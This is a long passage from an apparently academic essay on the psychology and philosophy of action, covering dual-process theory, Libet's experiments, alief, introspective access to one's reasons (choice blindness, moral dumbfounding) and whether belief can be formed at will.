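Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, think psychologists should stop dividing mental processes into two types. If there were two types, the four marks of automaticity should go together, so that unconscious processes would also be unintended, effortless and hard to stop. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown this, and that there are good reasons to think the marks are unrelated. Typing shows that they don't always go together, since it is effortless but intended.

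Evans, Stanovich and three other defenders of dual-process theory replied that Melnikoff and Bargh had criticized an outdated version of the theory. They said it needs only one defining difference between Type 1 and Type 2 thinking, whether or not other differences accompany it. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that such a theory would predict nothing, and quoted passages in which the same defenders described Type 1 thinking as fast, effortless and unconscious all at once.

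Melnikoff and Bargh are right that we can't tell from the label "Type 1" whether someone intended an action or could have stopped it. But they go too far in saying that a single difference between the two types predicts nothing. If Type 2 thinking needs working memory, making people remember a string of digits should disrupt it and leave Type 1 thinking largely intact, which psychologists can test.

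Wim De Neys, one of the five defenders, has since revised the theory more thoroughly. He and Bence Bago gave people reasoning problems and made them answer very quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little room for deliberation. The participants could then reconsider and change their answer. Many who ended with the right answer had given it the first time. De Neys concluded that intuition can also produce correct answers, and that people often have several intuitions of different strengths.

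This also helps explain when people start to deliberate. If intuition offered only the wrong answer, people would seem to have little reason to question it. De Neys proposes that people feel uncertain when two intuitions are about equally strong, and deliberate until the uncertainty drops. Anna would take her umbrella if the sky were black, but she might stop at the door and think if the clouds were patchy.

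### Brain signals before a decision

In the early 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot circle a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average they placed the urge about 0.2 seconds before the movement. But the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, began about 0.55 seconds before the movement. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person does.

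Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered another explanation in 2012. Brain activity is always drifting up and down. When people have no reason to move at a particular moment, they may move when this activity happens to cross a threshold, and the activity will usually have been rising just before then. Averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement would then produce a smooth build-up, even though no decision was made at its start. On this account, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, which is much closer to the time people report deciding.

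Libet's participants also had nothing to deliberate about, since it did not matter when they moved. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities. The readiness potential appeared when both charities would receive the same amount either way, but it was largely absent when the choice determined which one got $1,000. We can therefore learn little from Libet's experiment about decisions that people make for reasons.

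### The glass walkway

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass-floored walkway high above the canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, yet many tremble, grip the rail and shuffle along. In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler used this case to argue that belief and desire are not enough to explain what people do.

She proposed that the visitors also have an "alief". This is a single state with three parts, in this case an impression of a long drop, a feeling of fear and a readiness to back away. The look of the place triggers it, and it persists even though the visitors know the glass is strong. In another of her examples, people hesitate to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they know it is only fudge.

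Döring would describe the fear on the walkway much as she describes Fiona's fear of frogs, as a way of seeing something as dangerous. But Gendler includes the readiness to act in the same state. Her critics doubt that we need a new kind of state, because we already have the ideas of perception, fear and impulse. They seem to be right if the three can occur separately. A guide who crosses every day might still notice the drop and feel a little fear, but have no urge to back away. Gendler could say that the guide's alief has changed, but she would then need to explain why it was ever one state rather than three that usually occur together.

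Other philosophers say that the visitors have conflicting beliefs, and that part of them thinks the glass will break. This is hard to reconcile with how calmly they let their children follow them. Whichever description is best, the visitors cross mainly because they believe the glass will hold, though fear affects how they walk.

### Can an undeliberated act be done for a reason?

Suppose Anna picks up her umbrella while thinking about a meeting. When a colleague later asks why she brought it, she says it looked like rain. Could that have been her reason, even though she never considered it?

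Davidson's theory allows for action without deliberation, because it requires a belief and a pro attitude to cause the action but doesn't require the person to think about either. The philosopher Bill Pollard adds that people keep a kind of control over their habits, because they can step in and stop them. Suppose Anna picks up her brother's umbrella out of habit. She would have put it back if she had noticed, so her action is different from a reflex like blinking.

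The opposite answer is that the hallway prompted Anna and the weather had nothing to do with it. William James described an absent-minded man who goes to his bedroom to change for dinner, takes off his clothes and gets into bed. He had no reason to go to bed, since he wanted his dinner. He did it out of habit, because he usually got into bed after undressing there. If Anna acts from habit in the same way, her action only happens to fit her beliefs. She would be like Davidson's driver, who has a reason to signal but raises his arm to wave to a friend.

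I think each answer is right about some actions, and we can tell which one applies by asking whether the person would have done the same thing without the reason. Anna's belief about the weather helped guide her, however little she thought about it, if she would have left the umbrella at home under a clear sky, but not if she would have carried it through a month of drought. If taste was supposed to be the reason people ate popcorn at the cinema, it wasn't guiding those who ate it stale.

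The case is harder if Anna decided years ago to take an umbrella every day so that she would never have to check the forecast. She would then carry it even under a clear sky, for the same reason she adopted the policy. Her answer to her colleague would be wrong, though she might give it sincerely, as people often do when they misexplain their own actions.

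## Do people know the reasons for which they act?

When a colleague asks Anna why she brought her umbrella, she can answer at once, but it is less clear how she knows. She might remember her reason. Or she might infer it, much as her colleague could, from the fact that the sky was dark and people take umbrellas when it is.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices, so they usually infer their reasons. When asked for a cause, they pick one that seems plausible given their general ideas about why people do things. On this account, they are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't.

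In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the average frequency of related answers, such as the brand name Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

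People also reported influences that made no difference. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib, and they found the scene just as moving. Yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it added to the scene's impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. This strongly supports Nisbett and Wilson, because if readers could observe what had moved them, they should have judged the description's effect better than people who were guessing.

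However, we cannot infer from the experiments how often people are wrong in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes.

### The stockings

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

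Some shoppers may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised a more serious objection in 1978, which Newell and Shanks develop in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper switches to each new pair if it seems no worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. Position affects the order in which she looks, but she is choosing by quality, just as she says. Similarly, someone who views a different flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one has not been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

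Newell and Shanks think researchers should meet four conditions before they call an influence unconscious. They should ask about the information the person used to choose, ask during the choice or straight afterwards, and provide the same cues that were present during the choice. The answers should also not depend on irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to please the researcher. Asking shoppers about position fails the first condition if they were comparing quality. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

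Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way, so the explanation is only plausible. If it is right, the shoppers, like Othello, acted on a false belief, but they knew what their reason was. A shopper who took the last pair because she thought it was finer correctly reported that as her motivating reason, even though she didn't know why the pair had seemed finer.

### Choice blindness

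Comparing groups cannot show that any particular person is wrong about her reasons. A student who said she liked the Tide box might have named Tide without seeing the word pairs. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to show that an individual is wrong. An experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, he handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times with each person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

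Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when counting those they later said they had noticed. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two women looked very different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

In most cases, then, people explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without intending to deceive. Others described the original face, for example by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Many answers were too general to fit one face better than the other.

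Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as emotional, detailed and confident as those of real ones. A reason can therefore feel convincing to the person who gives it even though it played no part in her choice. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical possibility, that people usually confabulate even when nobody has tricked them. The similarity between the explanations is weak evidence for this, because false memories can also be as vivid as true ones, yet people still remember a great deal correctly.

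Researchers have since used the same method on political opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed voters during a Swedish election campaign on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly changed some answers to fit the opposing side and asked the voters to explain them. The voters detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions after seeing a summary of their altered answers.

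*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they had not noticed the change, which suggests that their original opinions still had some effect. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. The paper suggests that people interpret their own survey answers and infer the reasons behind them, much as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. But a completed survey is normally good evidence of what someone thinks, so it is reasonable to trust it.

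### Moral dumbfounding

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that people usually find reasons for their moral judgements only after making them. According to his social intuitionist model, someone who hears about an act quickly and automatically senses that it is right or wrong. This intuition produces her judgement, and she then looks for reasons to support it. The model is "social" because other people influence her intuitions, both through the arguments they give and by approving or disapproving. Haidt accepts that private reasoning can change a judgement, but thinks it seldom does.

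His most famous evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people maintain a moral judgement even though they can't give a reason for it. In an unpublished study, he and two colleagues told 31 students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students objected, an interviewer reminded them that no harm had been done. The share who thought the act was acceptable rose only from 20 to 32 per cent. Many of the others eventually said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

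In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had reasons but did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that neither the siblings nor those close to them would face bad consequences.

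Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. None of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. At some point, 15 of the 21 said they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still thought there would be bad consequences. The researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 students, who all agreed that they should not have given up their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur.

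Some students even gave up the objection that the siblings *could* have been hurt, though the counterarguments did not address it. Taking a risk can be wrong even when no one is hurt, as it is when a drunk driver gets home safely.

A third study had 53 students, of whom only 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had condemned the siblings, and after further interviews only one still held a judgement that he could not reconcile with his other views.

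McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that agreeing with a reason does not show that a judgement is based on it. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because it would be too much effort. His friend John adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees with John's reason, but he did not decline because of it.

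McHugh and colleagues therefore asked 110 people to explain their judgement of Julie and Mark in their own words. They attributed a person's judgement to a reason only if the person gave that reason and also endorsed it in answer to a separate question. This left 52 people, eight of whom said the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with it, 12 had endorsed a principle that Royzman and colleagues would have counted as a reason to condemn it.

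This shows that endorsement is a poor test. But the new test may have the opposite flaw, since people can have a reason they fail to put into words when first asked. Even on this test, only about 7 per cent of the whole sample were dumbfounded.

The dispute also leaves open whether the students believed the act was harmful before they judged it wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Fredrik Björklund found that an attention task increased dumbfounding without changing people's judgements. This fits Haidt's model, because the distraction seems to have interfered with finding reasons but not with judging.

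But Fine (2006) argues in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* that moral judgements may become automatic through earlier reasoning, and that new reasoning can sometimes interrupt them. For example, someone who decided years ago that lying is wrong need not work it out again each time she hears a lie.

### When people report their reasons accurately

People seem to know more about their choices when researchers ask in a better way. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which doctors decided what to prescribe for 130 imaginary patients. The researchers used these decisions to calculate how much weight each doctor had given to 13 pieces of information, such as the patient's age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of such weights and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. They included their own chart 48 per cent of the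 time, whereas guessing would have given 25 per cent.

Newell and Shanks conclude that the research they reviewed offers little convincing evidence of unconscious influence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) warn against inferring that no such influences exist.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested people's knowledge of their choices more directly. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, each described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with weights they estimated from the choices.

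In the standard model, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each *x* is how the home scores on an attribute and each *w* is the weight the person gives to that attribute. Suppose Nora gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.2 and everything else 0. A home that scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen is then worth 0.75 to her, while one that scores 0.5 and 1 is worth 0.575, so she should choose the first. Given enough of her choices, a computer can work backwards to the weights that best predict them. The researchers also fitted models of simpler methods, such as choosing by a single attribute.

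People's reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at an average of 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. The average was 0.57 when people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower when those people were excluded. People were worse at identifying how they chose. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it completely right, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

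Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour no better than an observer could. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other participants all of someone's choices and paying them to estimate that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own. The choosers therefore knew something the observers did not, which may have come from observing their own thinking or from other knowledge about themselves, such as how much they hate small kitchens.

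The result surprised decision scientists. When Morris and colleagues described the first studies to 147 of them, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and none predicted more than 0.80.

The task made self-knowledge easier than it often is, because people saw the attributes listed in a table and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied influences that people had no reason to consider, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Someone can know that she cares more about size than kitchens without knowing that she tends to favour the last home she sees.

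### Reasons composed after the act

When a person explains choosing a photograph that was secretly swapped for the one they picked, they may sincerely feel that the woman's dark hair is a reason to choose her. The hair is a felt reason for the choice they think they made, but it was not their motivating reason, because it played no part in their actual choice. A felt reason explains an act only if it influenced the person by the time they acted, and how strongly they feel it afterwards is poor evidence that it did. Researchers can learn more by asking people before they act, or by changing the consideration and seeing whether they act differently.

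An explanation given only after one choice may still affect the next. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people rejected outcomes they had wanted, because they had reached them through the wrong movement, and their preferences later changed. Similarly, someone who has just explained why she likes dark hair might give it more weight next time, although her explanation would still be wrong about her first choice.

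A person can be wrong about which reason moved her and still have acted for a reason, so confabulation does not show that reasons have no effect on action. Davidson's poisoner might sincerely say that he acted to spare Charles suffering when he actually acted to get Charles out of the way. The people who received the wrong photograph had presumably chosen the first woman because something about her appealed to them, even if they could not later say what.

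The Family Radio members' expectation that the world would end seems to have affected what they did, since it is hard to see why they would otherwise have turned down almost $500. If reasons never affected behaviour, taking that expectation away would have made no difference to their choice.

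## Can anyone believe something just by deciding to?

The Family Radio members turned down almost $500 because they believed the world was about to end. Suppose a researcher had instead offered them $500 to stop believing it. They could have announced at once that they had changed their minds, and made plans for the summer, but it is much less clear that they could have stopped believing it just by deciding to.

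The view that people can sometimes decide what to believe is called doxastic voluntarism, from the Greek *doxa*, meaning opinion. Its opponents, involuntarists, think that nobody ever can. Most philosophers who write about the question today are involuntarists, but they disagree about why we can't.

### Four grades of control

In 1988 the philosopher William Alston distinguished four grades of control over belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) uses them to organise the debate.

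| Grade | Ordinary example | Example with belief |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control: doing something just by deciding to | Picturing a pink elephant | Disputed |
| Immediate control: doing it straight away by doing something else | Turning on a light | Opening a book to find out the first word on page 3 |
| Long-range control: bringing it about through a long project | Losing weight | Coming to share a party's views by reading only its newspapers |
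| Indirect influence: affecting it without aiming to, or with little chance of success | Sleeping better after taking up a sport for fun | Changing one's politics after spending time with relatives who disagree |

Basic control is direct, and the other grades of control are indirect. Alston thought that people control something only if they usually succeed when they try. Pascal told those who wanted to believe in God to take holy water and have masses said, but some people could do this for years and never believe. By Alston's standard, then, Pascal's advice may offer only influence over belief.

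Hardly anyone denies that people have some indirect control over their beliefs, and the dispute is about direct control. In an example of indirect control from Richard Feldman, someone who wants to believe that the lights in her office are off can turn them off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* reports a consensus that people can control their beliefs in this way, by changing the world.

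A bribe or a threat can also change a belief by providing evidence. In *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (Bennett, 1990), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagines telling someone who thinks Bennett would never threaten anybody, "Believe that I am capable of threats! If you don't, I'll kick you". The threat might well work, but only because it shows that the belief is true.

### Belief and acceptance

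When Anna's brother planned his wedding as though it would rain, he accepted something he did not believe. He could do that just by deciding to, because accepting it only affected how he planned. Alston argued that many people who seem to choose a belief are really accepting something in this way. A scientist who "decides to believe" a theory may only be adopting it as a working hypothesis.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person would be surprised to be wrong. Anna's brother would not be surprised by sunshine, since he thought rain unlikely all along.

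Bennett uses "belief" to mean a high credence, so he asks the slightly different question of whether anyone could raise a credence at will. He admits that the word "belief" may fit another state better. In a fair lottery with a thousand entrants, you should be 99.9 per cent confident that any given entrant will lose. If that were enough for belief, you would believe of each entrant that they will lose, while knowing that one will win.

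### Descartes and his critics

Philosophers have disagreed about this for centuries. René Descartes held that people make judgements by an act of will and can refrain from believing anything that is not completely certain. This allowed him to blame people, not God, for their errors. Thomas Hobbes objected that when people follow a valid argument or hear a credible report, they believe it whether they want to or not. John Locke thought that people have no direct control over their religious beliefs, and concluded that rulers should not try to change them by force. But he allowed that people can choose what to investigate, and may have a little direct control when the evidence is ambiguous. David Hume pointed out that we can imagine a man's head on a horse's body, but cannot make ourselves believe that such an animal existed. He argued that if belief were just an extra idea added to the thought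 of something, we could believe whatever we liked, because we can combine ideas as we please.

### Half a billion dollars

Alston asked his readers to imagine that someone offers them $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. His argument was roughly this:

1. If people could believe things just by deciding to, someone who cared more about the money than the truth could earn it.
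2. Nobody could earn it.
3. So people cannot believe things just by deciding to.

The second premise is hard to deny. The first is weaker, because people who can't believe an obvious falsehood may still have some choice about what to believe on less obvious matters, just as people who can't lift a house can still lift a chair.

Alston argued that people have no direct control over believing obvious truths, since such control would require being able to believe obvious falsehoods. Harvard University's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a seminar handout, points out that this does not follow. To control the belief that one and one make two, a person would need to be able to stop believing it, but not to believe that they make three.

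Alston thought that when a claim is neither obviously true nor obviously false, a person automatically believes whatever seems most likely at the time. Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, offers himself as a counterexample. He finds one theory of knowledge more plausible than its rivals but has not made up his mind about it. He also notes that "I can't do it, so nobody can" is a much worse argument than "I can do it, so somebody can". This is a fair criticism of Alston, who relied mainly on asking readers to look into their own minds. However, people can also be wrong in thinking that they have managed to believe at will.

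### Williams's argument from truth

Alston's argument concerns what human minds happen to be able to do. The British philosopher Bernard Williams wanted to show that no possible being could believe at will, because of what belief is. He said that beliefs "aim at truth", meaning in part that to believe something is to take it to be true. Harvard University's handout reconstructs his argument along these lines:

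1. If a person can believe at will, she must be able to know that she can.
2. She can know this only if she could know, of a belief she still holds on the same basis, that she acquired it at will.
3. To acquire a belief at will is to acquire it regardless of whether it is true.
4. Nobody can know that they hold a belief on a basis that has nothing to do with whether it is true.
5. So nobody can believe at will.

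Suppose Nora decides to believe that her lost cat is alive. If she remembers that she believes it only because she decided to, she will see that she has no grounds for it and will find it hard to keep believing it.

Each of the first three premises is open to doubt. In 1979 Barbara Winters objected to the first, because people can have abilities they don't know about. She also pointed out that someone can acquire a belief in one way and keep it for another reason. For example, a child may learn from a teacher where the Louvre is and later see it for herself.

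Winters imagines asking a woman to decide to believe that a gentleman, not a hungry tiger, is waiting in the next room. She then leaves a loaded gun behind and walks in. She seems to have the belief, but Winters thinks she can recognise it as her belief only if she thinks something supports it, such as the lack of growling. Winters therefore defends a more modest claim, that people cannot think they believe something while thinking that the belief began, and continues, in a way unconnected with its truth. This is plausible, but it does not rule out belief at will, since the woman might start believing by a decision and continue because the room is quiet.

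Bennett challenges the second premise with a story about a community called Credam. Its members can acquire a belief at once because they want to have it, but they then forget how they got it. They can do this only with beliefs that they already had some evidence for and could sanely have accepted. When researchers pay volunteers to believe things that clash badly with their other beliefs, the volunteers always fail. If a Credamite later learns from a friend that he willed himself to believe something, he usually loses the belief and remembers how he acquired it. The Credamites therefore know that they can believe at will, but none of them ever knows that a belief he currently holds was acquired that way.

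The handout says that its version of Williams's argument avoids this counterexample. It suggests that people know what they can do from knowing particular things they are doing, and perhaps have done. But a Credamite who has regained his memory knows of a particular occasion when he believed at will, and that seems enough for him to know that he can.

Bennett does not think Credam is possible. He tells the story to show that Williams has not explained why it is impossible. He also argues that Williams's reasoning would rule out too much. Someone who knew that a hypnotist had given her a belief would have just as much trouble keeping it, yet Williams accepted that hypnosis could produce beliefs. We can even imagine a woman who snaps her fingers and becomes convinced that tomorrow will be sunny. A good explanation would have to show why she could do this by snapping her fingers but not simply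 by deciding to. Bennett looked for such an explanation and admitted he had failed to find one.

Williams also argued that beliefs about the world must be regularly connected with what people perceive, and that beliefs produced at will would not be. Bennett replied that most beliefs must come from perception, but a few could come from elsewhere. Those few would still be beliefs because they would combine with the person's desires and other beliefs to guide what she did.

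In 1994 Dion Scott-Kakures proposed another explanation. When a person intends to form a new belief, her current view of the world does not support it, but her view after forming it would. He argued that she cannot guide herself from one view to the other, because she would have to lose sight of her reasons for making the change. Some philosophers think intentional action requires this kind of guidance. If direct control requires it too, she cannot have direct control over her beliefs. Dana Radcliffe replied that a person need not regard the belief she intends to form as unjustified. Someone who has heard few arguments about whether God exists, for instance, may see nothing wrong with believing either way. Like Alston's argument, Scott-Kakures's is therefore most convincing when the evidence is clearly against the belief.

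### Hieronymi's argument from settling a question

In 2006 Pamela Hieronymi offered an explanation that depends less on what people remember about their beliefs. She started from Bennett's view that an activity is voluntary if a person can do it in response to practical reasons, such as a reward. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. To believe at will is to believe something immediately for practical reasons.
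2. To believe something is to settle the question of whether it is so, and a person can settle a question only for reasons that she takes to bear on it.
3. Practical reasons for a belief bear on whether it would be good to have, not on whether it is true.
4. So nobody can believe at will.

Suppose Nora would sleep better if she believed that her cat was alive. That gives her a practical reason to believe it, but it does not help her work out whether the cat is alive. It could help her decide whether to take steps that might make her believe it, such as talking to an optimistic neighbour. *Believing at Will* (Hieronymi, 2009) compares the inability to believe at will with an artist's inability to draw a square circle, which is not due to a lack of skill.

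Kieran Setiya objected that this argument also implies that people cannot voluntarily form intentions, not even an intention to get themselves to believe something. Intending to do something means settling the question of whether to do it, and a reward just for having the intention does not bear on that question.

Hieronymi thinks this result is correct, and a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka supports her view. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would get the money before the time came to drink, and you could keep it without drinking. It is hard to see how you could intend to drink the toxin, since you know you will have no reason to.

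Hieronymi's answer is persuasive, but it makes the conclusion about belief less striking. We usually regard our intentions as up to us, so if they are not voluntary in her sense, a belief that is not voluntary may still be up to us in some other way. Her argument also leaves open whether someone could choose between two answers when the evidence seems to allow both. It concerns reasons people can decide on, so it does not rule out a wish influencing a belief without the person noticing.

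### When the evidence seems to allow either answer

Voluntarists have mostly concentrated on cases where the evidence is inconclusive. Carl Ginet describes a juror who decides to believe that a defendant is guilty, and a driver fifty miles from home who decides to believe that he locked the front door. The driver has some evidence, since he usually locks it, but not enough to compel him to believe he did.

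Alston could say that the driver has only accepted that he locked the door, so that he could carry on with his trip. Suppose a neighbour then phones to say that the door is wide open. If the driver thinks "I was afraid of that", Alston is probably right. If he is astonished, he seems to have believed that he locked it. Even then, he may have come to believe it by thinking about how careful he usually is, not by deciding to.

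Roeber gives a more careful argument. In his example, you are walking across a meadow towards a brown object in a tree, which could be a bird or a plastic bag. You should suspend judgement when you are far away, and believe that it is a bird when you are close. He thinks that at some point in between, your evidence may support believing it and suspending judgement equally well. This is different from a bird and a bag being equally likely, in which case you should suspend judgement.

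What matters for his argument is that a person can think she is at such a point, even if she is wrong. Roeber's main example is a murder trial. After hearing all the evidence against Jones, he thinks that he could reasonably believe she is guilty or reasonably suspend judgement, and he feels compelled to do neither. He prefers to risk an error than to miss a truth, so he decides to believe that she did it and thinks to himself, "Okay, Jones did it". His argument is:

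1. He judged at will that Jones is guilty.
2. That judgement was itself a belief.
3. So he believed at will that Jones is guilty.

He uses "at will" to mean that he decided to do it and that his intention directly caused him to. The word "directly" excludes cases like Feldman's light switch and deviant ones like Davidson's climber.

Kurt Sylvan has argued that evidence never permits two different attitudes, so believing at will is always irrational. Roeber replies that believing at will could still be possible. It might not even be irrational, because if the evidence in fact required him to believe that Jones was guilty, he would be choosing to believe what he should.

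The second premise is more open to objection. Nishi Shah and David Velleman hold that a judgement is a mental act, whereas a belief is a state that the act may or may not produce. On their view, Roeber could think "Jones did it" without coming to believe it. Roeber answers that beliefs can be very brief. A teacher who hears a student's name on the first day of class believes it is his name, even if she forgets it as soon as the next student speaks.

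He is right about that, but how long the state lasts matters less than whether it would affect what a person does or expects. The teacher would have called the student by his name if she had spoken to him straight away. But if Roeber would be no more willing than before to bet on Jones's guilt, and no more surprised to learn that she was innocent, then telling himself that she is guilty has not made him believe it. Roeber claims only that involuntarists have not shown that judgements aren't beliefs, not that he has proved they are. His example therefore leaves belief at will possible, but only when people find their evidence this evenly balanced, which probably does not happen often.

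### Choosing which doubts to take seriously

Brian Weatherson thinks people have control over many more beliefs than this, because they can raise and dismiss doubts. In one of his examples, Mark sees a juice carton in the fridge and concludes that there is juice, but his housemate has put the carton back empty. Mark blames himself, since this often happens in his house and he could have stopped to consider it. Later, Mark's football team is eight goals behind with 15 minutes left, and he is reluctant to go to the cinema in case they recover. After his housemates tease him, he sees that a recovery is unrealistic and comes to believe that the team will lose.

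These cases show that people have some control over how carefully they think. But Mark could have checked his conclusion about the juice only by first doing something else, such as remembering his housemate's habits, which is indirect control. In the football case, he seems simply to have realised that his doubt was poorly founded. Weatherson still thinks the beliefs are voluntary and gives less weight to the difference between direct and indirect control.

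Danny Frederick goes further, arguing that no evidence is ever decisive, so people can doubt any belief they are aware of and then recover it by dismissing the doubt. But imagining that a belief is false is not enough to give it up. Anna can always imagine that her umbrella will leak, but she can do so and remain just as confident that it won't.

### Responding to evidence as a kind of freedom

Compatibilists about free will think that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it. On one common version, an action is free if it results from a process that responds to the person's reasons. Matthias Steup argues that most beliefs are free in this sense too. A juror who weighs the evidence and concludes that the defendant is guilty would have concluded something else if the evidence had been different. Steup thinks it would be "chauvinism" to count actions as free because they respond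 to practical reasons, but not count beliefs as free when they respond to evidence.

He also thinks people often believe things intentionally, even when they don't deliberate. He compares this with brushing one's teeth, which is intentional even when it is automatic.

Sharon Ryan uses a similar comparison to answer Alston's offer of money. She imagines driving past a mother and child walking along the road. She could not bring herself to run them over, even for a million dollars, but she still drives past them freely. She argues that, likewise, being unable to believe that the sky is green does not show that she lacks freedom in what she believes about it.

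But the two inabilities are different. Ryan could turn the wheel if she came to want to hit the pedestrians, whereas Alston's readers may want the money very badly and still be unable to believe the claim that would earn it. Ryan could answer that evidence plays the part in belief that wanting plays in action, so the readers could believe the claim if they had good evidence for it. She would be right, but she would be conceding Alston's point that they cannot believe it just because they want to.

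### Beliefs that make themselves true

Williams assumed that a belief acquired at will is acquired regardless of whether it is true. Rik Peels challenges this with the case of Dr Transparent, a scientist who can read minds perfectly. Dr Transparent promises to give you $10 if, within the next minute, you come to believe that he will. If you believe that he won't, you get nothing. You will be right whichever you believe, so Peels concludes that you can choose either belief at will without ignoring the truth.

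*Leaps of Knowledge* (Reisner, 2013) has a similar example with numbers. Alice is connected to a flawless mind-reading machine. She has to predict what number a screen will display in 20 seconds, and she knows that the number depends on her prediction. If she predicts a number *n*, the screen will show *n*/2 + 1 when *n* is zero or more, and *n*/2 − 1 when *n* is negative. Whenever she changes her mind, the 20 seconds start again. If she has no belief about the number, the screen will show 16.

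Suppose Alice believes that the number will be 100. She can work out that the screen will then show 51, so she changes her prediction to 51. But then it will show 26.5, and so on. For her prediction to be right, *n* must equal the number that it produces. For numbers from zero up, this means that

*n* = *n*/2 + 1, so *n* = 2.

For negative numbers, it means that

*n* = *n*/2 − 1, so *n* = −2.

| First prediction | Predictions that follow |
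|---|---|
| 100 | 51, 26.5, 14.25, … |
| 16 | 9, 5.5, 3.75, … |
| 2 | 2 |
| −2 | −2 |
| −16 | −9, −5.5, −3.75, … |

Each new prediction halves the distance to 2 or −2, so Alice never reaches either number this way. If she gives up and has no belief, she knows that the screen will show 16, and the process starts again. She could end the process by simply believing that the number will be 2, or that it will be −2. Either belief would be true, and she would know it.

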